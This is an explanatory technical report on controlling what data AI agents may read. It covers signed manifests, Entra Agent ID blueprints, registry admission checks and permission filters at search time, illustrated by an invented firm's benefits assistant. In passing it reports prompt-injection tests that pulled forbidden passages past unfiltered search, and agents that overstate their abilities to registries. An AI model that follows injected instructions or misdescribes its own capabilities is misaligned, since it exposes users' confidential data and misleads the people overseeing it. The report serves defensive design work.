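The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined before signing. S_max is the widest set of permissions that this particular agent may ever use. The agent identifier is derived from the developer, the code package and the setting the agent runs in. Before signing, the registry also verifies the person or organisation operating the agent.

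The agent then collects a manifest credential for each of its skills and tools. A skill is a code package that the agent runs itself, and the package's author signs its credential. A tool is an outside service, and the service's provider signs its credential. Every credential contains the identifier of the agent that may use it, so another agent can't present it. If the benefits assistant copied the payroll agent's credential for searching salaries, it couldn't use the copy, because the credential contains the payroll agent's identifier and the assistant doesn't have the private key needed to pose as that agent.

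Anyone considering whether to work with the agent makes four checks on each credential:

- The signature comes from the skill's author or the tool's provider.
- The credential names the agent presenting it.
- The permissions it requires fall within the agent's S_max.
- It has not expired, and nobody has revoked it.

Separate credentials make updates easier, because a change to one tool affects only that tool's credential. In Zhou's design, the same change invalidates the certificate for the entire list. But InterSAGE has no hash of the complete list, so an agent can acquire a new tool within its S_max without causing a mismatch. If the benefits assistant's S_max is wide enough to include payroll, the main remaining obstacle is getting a credential from the payroll service.

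InterSAGE has a stricter rule than Zhou's for agents that create other agents. The new agent's permissions must be a subset of its parent's, so the benefits assistant could not create a helper that reads payroll unless the assistant was allowed to read it too. Zou and colleagues call InterSAGE a positioning paper and leave benchmarks and detailed proofs to later work, so there are no timings to compare with Zhou's.

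*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes that a central login server issue a signed token that identifies the running agent and can also list its capabilities. The proposal recommends this list but does not require it. The entries are short labels, so organisations would still have to agree on how to write a folder or site as a label.

### Binding through a directory

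Microsoft Entra ID is a directory of an organisation's staff and program accounts, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. Entra Agent ID was generally available by May 2026, according to Entra Diff's *Service Dependencies* (2026), part of a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. A second log, Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, records that in September Microsoft began automatically moving agents built in Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, to the new identities.

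Each agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template for agents of one kind. Suppose the invented firm has twelve offices and wants a benefits assistant for each. The process Microsoft describes would work as follows.

1. The developer lists the permissions the assistants need on the blueprint. This list, called "required resource access", is a declaration and grants nothing.
2. The developer also marks the services whose permissions the assistants may inherit from the blueprint.
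3. An administrator reviews the declared permissions and consents to them for the firm.
4. The blueprint creates twelve agent identities, which inherit the approved permissions from the marked services.
5. When an assistant needs data, Entra issues it an access token. The token combines the inherited permissions with any that an administrator has granted to that assistant alone.

The administrator approves the permissions once instead of twelve times, and assistants created later inherit them too. In Microsoft's example for highly privileged agents, the developer leaves inheritance off so that every installation needs a new decision.

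The blueprint's declaration is a version of D, and the token shows part of G. The two can differ even when everyone follows the process. An agent's software can later request another permission. If the administrator agrees and the service is marked as inheritable, all twelve assistants receive that permission, even though the original declaration didn't include it. Microsoft states that inherited permissions don't appear on an agent's own page in the administration site or through the interface that management software uses. A reviewer who looks only at the agent's page will therefore underestimate its access, so reviewers also need to check the blueprint or a token.

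### Listed scopes and "all allowed"

In Entra, a "scope" is a permission to use a service on a user's behalf, such as to read files, which is broader than a knowledge scope. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, agents can inherit these permissions from their blueprint in two ways. With listed scopes, they inherit only the permissions that someone has named. With "all allowed scopes", they inherit every such permission the blueprint holds for a service, including any that an administrator grants later.

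Suppose the firm approves file reading in July. In November one office wants its assistant to read email too, and the administrator grants that permission to the blueprint. Email and files both come under Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's general interface to its services. Under "all allowed", the other eleven assistants can now get access to email, although nobody considered whether they needed it. With listed scopes, none of the assistants inherits the email permission until somebody adds it to the list. The administrator could also grant it directly to the one assistant that needs it.

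The guide advises starting with a short list of essential permissions, but Microsoft's pages conflict on whether this option exists. *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* offers only "all allowed" and "none", while Microsoft's developer reference also includes listed scopes. The security company Semperis uses a listed scope in its walk-through. Entra Diff recorded that Microsoft had removed an internal note questioning support for listed scopes, but found no evidence that the product had changed.

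An organisation should therefore test the option before relying on it. If listed scopes are unavailable, the organisation can still turn inheritance off and grant permissions to each agent separately, but it would then need the twelve approvals that the blueprint was meant to avoid.

### One blueprint, many agents

A blueprint also concentrates risk. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that one blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each organisation that uses it, all relying on credentials stored on the blueprint. Anyone who gains control of the blueprint can act as any of its agents, with that agent's access. If a supplier's blueprint serves several customers, a breach at the supplier can reach all of them.

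Keeping credentials in one place also has advantages. Administrators have fewer secrets to protect, and nobody can take over a single agent by adding a credential to it. In an emergency, an administrator can disable the blueprint, which Microsoft says prevents all the blueprint's agents from authenticating. However, this means a problem with one agent may stop 250 from working.

The firm could limit the damage by using separate blueprints for agents with different levels of access. If the payroll agent shared a blueprint with the benefits assistants, turning inheritance off would keep its permissions from spreading to them. But that wouldn't protect the payroll agent from someone who controlled the blueprint, because it would still depend on the shared credentials.

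### Comparing the two methods

Anyone who trusts a certificate's issuer can check the certificate, which makes certificates useful between organisations. A directory record is simpler to run inside one organisation. Administrators can change permissions in the directory without reissuing anything, and Entra logs the changes. But the binding is only as reliable as the people and software that control the directory.

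The two methods also respond to different events. In the table, the assistant's certificate follows Zhou's design and includes its list of sites.

| Event | Capability-bound certificate | Entra blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| The owner adds payroll to the manifest | The hash changes and access stops | The record stays the same |
| A developer alters an open-source search tool | The hash changes and access stops | The record stays the same |
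| An administrator grants a further permission without editing the manifest | The hash stays the same | The record changes, and under "all allowed" every agent inherits the permission |
| Somebody copies payroll files into the benefits site | The hash stays the same | The record stays the same |

The blueprint doesn't record the new manifest entry because the blueprint lists permissions on services, while the manifest lists sites. Even the name of a narrow permission such as Sites.Selected doesn't show which sites an administrator has selected. To detect changes to either the manifest or the permissions, an organisation could store the manifest's hash in its directory, next to the agent's identity. A registry could then compare the stored hash with the hash of the manifest in use, and check the permissions separately.

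### A scope's name and its contents

Neither method detects payroll files being copied to the benefits site. The site keeps its identifier, so the manifest and its hash don't change, but the site now holds 41,200 documents instead of 1,200. The assistant can read 41,500 documents in total, and 40,000 of them (96.4%) are payroll files it doesn't need. The users' own permissions may not help, because files copied to a shared site usually take on that site's access settings. Any employee who could read the benefits policies could then read the salaries too.

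Signing the manifest fixes the names of the assistant's knowledge scopes, but not what people store under those names. InterSAGE has the same limit, since its hashes cover a skill's code or a tool's interface but not the data behind them. Zhou acknowledges that the certificates don't govern the content of data flows, and suggests combining them with methods such as taint tracking, which tags data at its source and follows it through a system.

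The firm could extend the binding to the contents in several ways. The costs below are rough calculations for the invented firm, not measurements.

It could hash all 1,500 documents, hash the resulting list, and put that hash in the manifest. One copied payroll file would then change the manifest's hash, but so would every corrected typo, and the assistant would stop working each time until somebody approved the change. This might suit a few documents that rarely change, but not a site that staff edit every day.

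A versioned index is more practical. The assistant would search a fixed copy of the documents, identified in the manifest by its version number and hash. New files would not reach the assistant until somebody approved the next version. If the personnel department changed 15 documents a week and a reviewer spent a minute on each, the work would take 13 hours a year. The reviewer would also be very likely to notice 40,000 additions. The drawback is that, with weekly versions, the assistant could give employees the old leave policy for up to a week after it changed. The firm would also need a quick way to withdraw a document that should never have been in the index.

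Labels avoid this delay. The manifest could admit only documents in the benefits site labelled "staff information", so payroll files would stay out as long as they kept their own label. The search service would have to apply this rule, since Microsoft's manifest can't. Labelling all 44,600 of the firm's documents by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take about 372 hours. Software could do it faster, but the assistant could then read any copied payroll file that the software mislabelled as staff information. The manifest's hash would cover the rule but not the labels, so anyone able to relabel a document could let the assistant read it without changing the hash.

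The easiest measure is to restrict who can add files to the benefits site. If only three people in the personnel department can do so, a mass copy of payroll files becomes much less likely, although any of the three could still make the mistake. The firm could reasonably add a versioned index for a small collection of policies that changes slowly. Labels would suit a busy shared site better, because waiting a week for every new document would make the assistant much less useful.

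## What does an identity registry check before an agent is deployed?

Even if a manifest is authentic, up to date and bound to the right agent, the agent's credentials may give it access to far more data than the manifest lists. A check before deployment therefore has to compare the credentials with the manifest and block the deployment if they don't match. Engineers already do this for ordinary software and call it admission control.

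### Admission control

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across many machines, is a well-known example of checking programs before they run. To start a program, a developer sends Kubernetes a written description of it. Kubernetes checks who sent the description and whether that person may start programs. It then passes the description to admission controllers, software that can amend or reject it. A firm might use one to reject any program that would have full control of the machine it runs on. Kubernetes starts the program only if no controller rejects the description.

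*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), a design for a registry where people share agents, cites Android as another precedent. Android validates the permissions an app declares, both at installation and while the app runs.

These precedents apply only partly to agents. Kubernetes grants a program the machine privileges listed in its description. But the description also names an account the program uses, and that account's permissions are stored in other records, which admission controllers don't usually read. An agent's data access mostly works like the account's permissions. The access rights are stored separately from the agent's manifest, so a registry has to read both.

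### The check in order

An organisation could run the check as seven steps and stop at the first failure.

1. Resolve the identity. The registry looks up the agent's identifier and finds one agent, its public key and the account it will run under.
2. Verify the signature. The registry confirms that an approved signer signed this manifest for this agent, and that the agent holds the matching private key.
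3. Confirm the owner, dates and status. The agent needs a named owner who still works there and an expiry date in the future, and nobody may have revoked it.
4. Check each knowledge scope. Every site, folder or table on the list must exist, and no entry may be a wildcard, meaning an entry that stands for everything. A missing list counts as a wildcard wherever the format treats it as one.
5. Test D ⊆ C. Everything the manifest declares must fall within the ceiling for agents of this kind.
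6. Test G ⊆ D. The registry reads the access rights from the systems that hold the data, and confirms that the agent's credentials open nothing outside the manifest.
7. Decide. The registry admits the agent, refuses it, or quarantines it, which here means keeping it on record with its credentials suspended until a person has looked at it.

The order of the steps matters because step 6 depends on steps 1 and 4. The registry can't read an agent's access rights in step 6 until it has identified the agent's account in step 1. Step 4 is needed because if a manifest declares all of SharePoint, the comparison in step 6 will pass any SharePoint access the agent has.

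Step 6 looks only for excess. If the credentials open less than the manifest lists, a warning is enough.

### Two ways to fix a refusal

Suppose the firm's policy allows agents that answer staff questions to read any of its five data segments. The benefits assistant's manifest lists two of them, but its credentials open all five. The assistant passes the first five steps because the policy allows both listed segments. In step 6, the registry finds that the credentials also open payroll, medical leave and board papers, and it refuses the deployment.

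The owner can now ask for the three sites to be closed to the assistant, or add them to the manifest.

| | Segments declared | Segments granted | Result | Documents open but not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 2 | 5 | Refused at step 6 | 43,100 |
| Administrators withdraw the extra access | 2 | 2 | Admitted | 0 |
| The owner adds three sites to the manifest | 5 | 5 | Admitted | 43,100 |

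Adding the sites to the manifest is probably quicker, because the owner only has to edit a short file and have it signed again, while withdrawing the access may involve the administrators of three sites. An owner under pressure to launch therefore has a reason to choose the worse fix. The registry would then admit the assistant with the same access it had when it was refused.

The registry can't tell the two fixes apart, because N, what the assistant needs, isn't in any of the records it compares. A pass establishes only this, for the moment when the registry read them:

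G ⊆ D ⊆ C

Any excess must therefore lie within the ceiling, so a pass means little when the ceiling is loose.

The firm could make the second fix harder by having the registry treat a manifest that grows after a refusal as a new request and show the added lines to someone other than the owner. That person would still have to judge whether the assistant needs payroll data, and would want to know what the assistant is for.

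Some designs do record an agent's purpose. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) allows up to 128 characters for the purpose, but forbids services from using it to decide what the agent may do. The text is for people to read when they give consent or audit the agent. The restriction is sensible because software can't determine from "answers benefits questions" whether the agent needs medical leave files.

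It is an open question how often over-provisioned agents would pass such a check. Pautsch and colleagues plan to measure how many pass validation in AgentHub, but their paper has no results yet.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Singla's draft describes the most detailed procedure of the designs considered here. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that one author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF hasn't adopted it as a standard, and the June 2026 version expires on 12 December 2026.

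An agent's identifier in AIP comes from its public key. Software takes the SHA-256 hash of the key and keeps the first 128 bits, so anyone can confirm that the identifier and the key belong together. To register, an agent submits an identity record, a manifest, a signed token from whoever authorised it, and a label showing how thorough the consent procedure was. The registry then runs fifteen numbered checks in order, some with several parts. It must accept the whole submission or reject the whole of it. Among other things, it confirms that:

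- no other agent has the same identifier or key;
- the manifest names this agent and hasn't expired;
- the authority traces back to a person or organisation, never to another agent;
- the signature on the manifest belongs to whoever granted the permissions;
- the consent procedure was thorough enough for the riskiest permission requested.

If one agent creates another, the new agent's permissions must be a subset of its parent's, so the parent's manifest acts as a ceiling.

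For agents in the middle of three risk tiers, the record should include a hash that pins the agent to one version of its model. If the registry finds no hash, it can still accept the agent, but must attach a warning that stays on the record until somebody supplies the hash. In the highest tier, the registry must refuse an agent if the hash is missing.

Under AIP, an agent is denied any category of access that its manifest omits, and it can't read files if the list of folders is empty. The categories are fixed and don't include SharePoint sites, so the benefits assistant's owner would have to describe its two sites as file paths, or the registry would have to extend the format. A file path only has to be absolute, non-empty and no longer than 512 characters, so "/", the top of a file system, is valid. If a service treats a path as including everything beneath it, "/" is a wildcard that covers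 every file in the system.

AIP has a second procedure for services that receive requests from a registered agent. The service works through twelve numbered steps and rejects the request at the first one that fails. It finds the agent's public key, verifies the signature, looks for a revocation, follows the chain of authority back to a person or organisation, and confirms that the manifest covers the request. Two services that run the steps on the same request with the same registry data should reach the same answer.

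Neither procedure reads the data store's own access rights. If someone had added the benefits assistant to payroll's access list by mistake, AIP would still register it with a two-segment manifest. A payroll system that used AIP would reject the assistant's requests, because the manifest doesn't cover them. But if the payroll system also accepted ordinary logins, the assistant could get in with one.

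### Testing what an agent can do

Some registries test the agent itself as well as checking its documents. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a directory modelled on the system that turns website names into network addresses. A registration authority verifies the agent's identity and checks its submitted details against the directory's rules, possibly with human review, and obtains a certificate for the agent before listing it.

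The registry can also send the agent a challenge with a known answer. In the paper's example, an agent claims to recognise whether a text is positive or negative. The registry sends it a text whose tone is known, and compares the reply and the agent's stated confidence with what the agent claimed. It can repeat the test later, for instance after a change to the agent's code, and the agent could lose its registration if it fails repeatedly.

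This kind of challenge tests an agent's ability, whereas the deployment-time check is about permission. If the registry asks the benefits assistant how many weeks of parental leave the firm offers, a correct reply suggests that the assistant can read the policies, but doesn't show whether it can also read payroll. Another technique in ANS, the zero-knowledge proof, has the same limitation. It is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent could use one to prove that it has access to a patient database without disclosing any patient data. That would show G includes the database, but Step 6 requires evidence that G includes nothing else, which is much harder for an agent to supply about itself.

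Agents can also misdescribe themselves. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture for systems of many agents. It lists "false advertisement", outdated registries and missing details among the ways a search for a suitable agent can fail.

A registry should not rely on an agent's own account of what it can read, because agents can overstate their abilities. Pautsch and colleagues saw this happen when they set up eight agents with overlapping skills and wrote 24 requests, each with one best-suited agent. A search over the agents' written descriptions ranked the right agent first for 20 of the 24 requests (83.3%). When the software also interviewed the leading candidates, that figure fell to 73.6%, and the time per request rose from 0.57 seconds to about 101 seconds. The right agent was in the top three slightly more often with interviews, 98.6% of the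 time against 95.8%. These differences are uncertain with so few requests, and the researchers plan to test directly for overstated abilities.

AgentHub's prototype validates each manifest against a strict format when the developer publishes it, and stores the manifest under its hash. A separate log, which nobody can rewrite, is more useful for the check because it records when and why a version became active, deprecated, retired or revoked. The registry should never return a retired or revoked version to anyone who requests an agent.

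### Looking for wildcards

*Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2025) comes closest to step 4. It covers software agents, not necessarily containing a language model, that monitor a mobile phone network, propose changes and carry them out. The agents use a shared store of facts, and many of them can currently read the whole store.

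In the proposed design, an agent that registers must name the resources it will handle. It does this in three-part statements consisting of the agent, a relationship and a resource. A resource with no value counts as a wildcard, which would let the agent monitor and update everything. The registry therefore applies this rule:

LeastPrivilege(Agent, (Subject, Predicate, Object)) ⇐ ¬WildCardValue(Object)

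Under this rule, a statement satisfies least privilege if its object, the resource, is specific. The rule would reject the shorter of the two benefits manifests shown earlier, which included SharePoint without a list of sites. But it would accept a manifest that named payroll, or one that named all five segments individually, because it tests whether a scope is specific, which is easier than testing whether the agent needs it.

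The system then checks every query against the profile it built at registration. If an agent requests something outside its profile, the system ends the session and deletes the agent's records. Abdelrazek and colleagues report no tests of the design, so how well it works in a live network is unknown.

### Microsoft's agent registry

The Microsoft Entra Agent Registry, which older guides refer to, is now part of Agent 365, although Entra still manages agents' identities and access, according to Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*. Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) gives 1 May 2026 as the date when the registry and collections pages in Entra's administration site began to close. Microsoft began retiring the old interface for registering agents on 15 June. In *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), it warned that agents registered only through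 that interface would stop working unless somebody registered them again. Agents built in Microsoft's own Copilot Studio or Foundry were exempt.

According to Microsoft's *Agent 365*, a presentation of the product, new agents can go through an approval process run by the IT department. Administrators can also write rules that expire inactive agents, flag agents without an owner and block risky ones. Microsoft's developer documentation advises that someone be accountable for every agent identity, and provides fields for an owner and a sponsor. The rule for flagging agents without an owner suggests that some agents lack one.

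Microsoft also blocks certain permissions for all agents on its platform. The same documentation lists more than fifty blocked high-risk permissions in Microsoft Graph, with separate entries for agents acting for themselves and for a user. The list includes permissions to read every SharePoint site, every file or every chat, but not the narrower Sites.Selected permission. Because Microsoft blocks types of permission, it can stop an agent from having access to all sites but can't specifically block access to payroll this way.

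Microsoft's *Agent registry collections*, which describes the registry before its move to Agent 365, explains that a collection determines which agents can discover each other. An administrator might create one for the personnel department, so that only the agents in it can discover and work with one another. Collections don't control access to data, which depends on Entra groups that can contain people, devices and agents. Microsoft also provided a quarantined collection, whose members can't discover other agents. If the firm put its over-provisioned assistant there, the assistant might lose contact with the payroll agent but could still open the payroll files. A quarantine meant to protect data has to suspend the agent's credentials. Collections aren't on Microsoft's list of features that survived the move, so an organisation should confirm that they still exist before planning around them.

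### Reading the actual access rights

The table shows which steps each design supplies. Entries in the last column are what the organisation would still have to add.

| Step | Supplied by | Still to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Singla; Huang and colleagues; Microsoft | Identities for registered agents that lack one |
| 2. Signature | Singla; Huang and colleagues | A list of approved signers |
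| 3. Owner, dates, status | Singla; Pautsch and colleagues (status); Microsoft (owner) | Confirmation that the owner still works there |
| 4. Scopes | Abdelrazek and colleagues (wildcards) | Confirmation that each site exists |
| 5. Ceiling | Singla (agents created by agents); Microsoft (types of permission) | A ceiling that names segments of data |
| 6. Access rights | none | The whole comparison |
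| 7. Decision | Singla; Microsoft | A quarantine that suspends credentials |

Step 6 is missing partly because these designs are meant to work with many kinds of data store, each of which records permissions differently. An organisation knows which stores it has, so it can build the comparison itself.

One method is to read the permission records. For the benefits assistant, software would collect the access lists of all five sites and look for the assistant's account in each. It would also have to query SharePoint for the sites covered by the assistant's Sites.Selected permission, and include any access the assistant inherits from its blueprint.

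Another way to check is for the firm to put a harmless test file in each segment and have software try to open it with the assistant's credentials. Three attempts would cover the segments outside the manifest, and if any succeeded, the registry would refuse the deployment. The software should bypass the language model, because the model might decline to open the payroll file even though its credentials allow it, and the registry would then wrongly record that the assistant lacks access.

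This kind of test shows what the credentials actually allow, whichever rule is responsible. But it covers only the places where somebody put a test file. If the firm had a sixth segment that nobody had registered, the test would miss it. Reading the records might reveal it, so the two methods work better together.

Neither method gives a single answer for an agent that borrows its user's permissions. The registry can instead check that the platform limits the agent's searches to its manifest. It could sign in as a test user who can open all five sites, then confirm that the assistant's search tool returns nothing from the three sites missing from the manifest.

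### How the check can fail

The registry can check only the agents that someone submits to it. An employee can install an agent on a laptop and run it under their own login, which gives it the employee's access without a registry check. Microsoft (2026) announced tools that look for such agents on Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw and later extending to coding agents such as Claude Code. Administrators can block "common ways" of running OpenClaw, but not every way. In November, Microsoft described controls that restrict a risky agent on a computer without affecting the employee's own access, which is possible only if the agent has its own identity.

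Other agents reach the registry after they have gone live. Microsoft offers a preview feature that copies in agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce and Databricks platforms. This gives administrators a fuller inventory, but the agents may have been reading data for months. Checking these agents is an audit, and refusing one means shutting down something people already use. An organisation could order the audits by the sensitivity of the data each agent can read, starting with any that can open payroll or medical records.

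Out-of-date records cause another kind of failure. Systems keep copies of registry entries to save time. Huang and colleagues recommend that a copy in ANS last 300 seconds by default, so another agent might go on trusting the benefits assistant for up to five minutes after the firm withdrew it. Singla allows lower-risk services to rely on a list of revoked agents that the registry must update within 15 minutes, but requires a live lookup for sensitive operations. These delays are short and deliberate, but copies of access rights can be much older. If the registry works from a copy made at 2 a.m., and an administrator gives the assistant access to payroll at 9 a.m., the assistant will pass a check at 10 a.m. because the copy doesn't include its new access. Reading the rights live avoids this. It also helps to record which version of each record the registry used, as Sharma and Shah do in an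 example record that identifies a dated snapshot of the registry. An investigator can then work out whether the check was wrong or the access changed afterwards.

Access through groups is also easy to miss. Suppose the payroll site gives access to a group called "personnel applications", and somebody added the benefits assistant to that group a year ago for an unrelated reason. Payroll's access list names the group but not the assistant. Software that searches the five lists for the assistant's name finds it on two, reports that G = D, and admits an agent that can read 40,000 payroll documents. To catch this, the software has to look up the members of every group, and of any groups inside those groups. Opening a test file with the assistant's credentials would also reveal the access.

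Abdelrazek and colleagues avoid this by forbidding inherited permissions. Each agent gets its own profile, even if several have the same role, which makes access easier to read but harder to maintain. If the firm ran twelve benefits assistants, one for each office, it would need 24 grants to give them all access to their two sites. With a group, it would need two grants and twelve memberships, and a third site would take one more grant instead of twelve. A firm with many similar agents will probably want groups anyway. It could reserve some groups for agents alone and rerun the check on every member when a group gains access to something new.

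If the registry is unavailable, the system that deploys agents must either wait (fail closed) or deploy the agent without the check (fail open). Kubernetes lets administrators choose separately for each external admission controller. Singla requires services to reject a request if they need the registry and can't reach it, but lets lower-risk services keep working from a recent revocation list.

Failing closed is less disruptive at deployment than it is later. If the registry is down for two hours, the firm launches a new assistant two hours late, and the assistants already in service keep running. If every request depended on the registry, the same outage would stop all of them. There is therefore little reason to let a deployment through unchecked. When a launch can't wait, a named person could approve it with access to the benefits policies only, and the registry could run the full check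 as soon as it is back.

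## What has to be enforced after deployment?

Once an agent is live, its searches go straight to the systems that hold the data, bypassing the registry that admitted it. If somebody adds the benefits assistant to payroll's access list after the pre-deployment check, the assistant can read the payroll site even though its registered manifest lists only two other segments. Preventing this requires a separate control on each read. That control must sit outside the language model, in the data store or the search software in front of it, because input text can cause a model to ignore its instructions.

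### Search by meaning ignores permission

Most search software for agents looks for passages that are close in meaning to the question. It converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It then converts the question the same way and returns the passages with the closest numbers. This calculation doesn't depend on who is asking, so when an employee asks about sick pay, the closest match may well be a colleague's medical leave form.

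Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested a permission filter on 300 invented documents, split equally among finance, engineering and legal departments that shared one system. They ran 300 searches, each by someone in one department looking for another department's documents. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of the searches returned at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did. Because every search targeted forbidden material, the 98% to 100% rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary questions would leak, but it shows that ranking by relevance offers no protection. The filter added about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to reply.

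In a further test with 90 prompt injections, between 62% and 80% retrieved forbidden passages without the filter, and none did with it. The filter never interprets the prompt, so clever wording cannot get around it. It blocked leaks equally well whether the program controlling the agent ran on the user's side or on the server, but a user who controls that program can skip the filter. Running the program on the server prevents this, and in the tests it added about three seconds to each answer.

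Databases can apply a similar filter to individual rows. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) explains that with row-level security, the database adds the access rule to every query. This could limit employees to their own leave records. The model can't omit the rule because it doesn't write that part of the query.

The rule has to cover every table a query touches. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) audited the database of a service that keeps records for many hotels, whose records are supposed to stay separate. About two-fifths of the links between tables led from one hotel's records to another's at least once. The worst link did so in 15.72% of rows, and every such record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. They also found that more than three-quarters of the rows in one busy table had no hotel recorded, so the filter hid them. Hiding rows is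 safer than exposing them, but an agent that added up the visible rows would report far too low a total.

Some systems instead use a model to judge whether a passage is confidential or suits the user's role. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, favours fixed rules. It reports that Budigi and Sirigiri used row-level security to cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, but a difference of two leaks is too small to settle much. Work by Byun and colleagues shows the weakness of learned filters more clearly. Their filter for confidential business documents caught only 74.35% of what it should have when users didn't mention a project by name. However, fixed rules depend on correct labels, and the survey describes defences that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong.

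### Filtering before, during or after the search

*VADER* (2026), a paper on filtered search, distinguishes three stages at which to apply the filter. Pre-filtering removes forbidden passages and then compares the question with everything left. Inline filtering tests each passage as the search reaches it. Post-filtering searches everything and then discards the forbidden results.

Post-filtering is the easiest to build, but it can leave the agent with too few results. Suppose the agent needs k passages and the software fetches α times as many. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), the agent gets fewer than k whenever the hidden share of the fetched passages, h, satisfies

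h > 1 − 1/α

Suppose the invented firm puts all 44,600 documents in one index, with one passage per document. The benefits assistant may read 1,500 of them, so h averages 96.6% and α must be about 30. To get five usable passages, the software would have to fetch about 149. A question about sick pay would need more, because most of the nearest passages would be medical leave forms. Arceo and Narsing found that post-filtering returned all of the five best permitted results when the index held 100 passages, but only 0.2% of them when it held 50,000.

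Post-filtering is also the weakest arrangement for security, because the forbidden passages have already left the store when the filter runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it insufficient by itself. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) examined two systems that allow elaborate queries and concluded that post-filtering can fail to isolate data even when it removes the forbidden results.

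Filtering inside the search avoids the shortage of results, but each passage needs a copy of its permissions. If software split every payroll document into ten passages, a change to payroll's permissions could mean rewriting 400,000 records. Until the rewriting finishes, the search uses the old permissions. A second check against the current permissions, just before passages reach the model, would catch any permissions withdrawn in the meantime. The running example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines the two filters and keeps its most restricted data in a separate index.

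A separate index for each role, containing only what that role may read, needs no filter, but it takes more storage because the system has to copy every document that several roles share. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) measured the extra storage with a million Wikipedia passages, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. The table shows storage relative to one shared index.

| Pattern of permissions | Average share a user can read | One index per role | One index per combination of roles |
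|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role each | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× |
| Layered, up to three roles each | 12.8% | 7× | 134× |
| Layered, up to nine roles each | 28.5% | 7× | 408× |

HoneyBee is a compromise that copies only some of the shared documents. In the hierarchy, it answered queries up to six times as fast as a shared index with post-filtering, using 1.4 times the storage. With random permissions, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage, because there were no natural groups of documents to separate.

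Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra improved on this with Veda, a method that was 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee in their tests (*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, 2026). One index per role would have needed 5.3 to 15.1 times the storage on their data, whereas Veda's default budget was 1.1 times. They also found that a shared index with post-filtering missed 7% to 10% of the correct results when the question concerned material the user couldn't read. Separate indexes worked best for users with narrow access. They used one shared index with a filter for anyone who could read more than 80% of the data.

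The invented firm has an easier option, because its permissions mostly follow its five segments. It could build one index per segment and let the benefits assistant search two of them and merge the results. The firm would not need to copy any documents, and the indexes would match the entries in the manifest. The medical leave index would still need a filter if employees could open their own forms, since each person's permissions would differ.

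### Whose rights count?

All these filters need to know whose permissions to apply. Let U be the set of documents the user may open, written P(u) earlier. If the agent acts for the user, a request should reach only what both of them may read:

G ∩ U

If the agent acts under its own identity, the request reaches all of G, and the agent's answers can give a user information that U forbids. The table compares the two cases for the benefits assistant, first with access to its two proper segments and then with access to all five. The contractor may open only the staff handbook.

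| Person asking | For the user, G = 2 segments | Own identity, G = 2 segments | For the user, G = 5 segments | Own identity, G = 5 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 300 | 1,500 | 300 | 44,600 |
| Employee | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 44,600 |
| Personnel director | 1,500 | 1,500 | 44,600 | 44,600 |

The contractor's own rights protect the firm even when the assistant has too much access, but in the director's case protection still depends on a narrow G. The firm therefore needs both the check before deployment and the intersection at each request.

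Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a search service that applies a version of this rule. The calling application needs a role that lets it query, and the user needs permission for the document. If the service can't evaluate the permissions, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list.

In Microsoft Entra, an agent acting on a user's behalf uses "delegated" permissions, which are limited to that user's data. According to Microsoft's documentation, these permissions don't apply when the agent acts as itself, and it then has the full access an administrator granted it.

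An agent can also gain a third set of rights by accident, those of the person who built it. Copilot Studio lets this person, the maker, connect the agent's tools with their own credentials. Microsoft warns that a user might then retrieve information that only the maker's account may see. Connectors use the end user's credentials by default, and Microsoft's security scan warns makers who change this. Administrators can ban maker credentials, but agents that run on a schedule will then fail, because no user is present to sign in.

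The organisation could give a scheduled agent its own identity with a narrow G and limit who sees the output. If a nightly job summarised payroll for the finance team, everyone who received the summary would need permission to read the payroll data behind it.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same mistake in a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The compiler had permission to overwrite that file, although the user did not, so it wrote the debugging output over the billing records, which were lost.

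Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and its user's, and no way to state which one it was using. A benefits assistant with its own credentials has much the same problem. When it searches payroll on an employee's behalf, the payroll site can verify that the agent is authorised but not whether the employee is. Sending the user's identity with the request lets the site check that user's access too.

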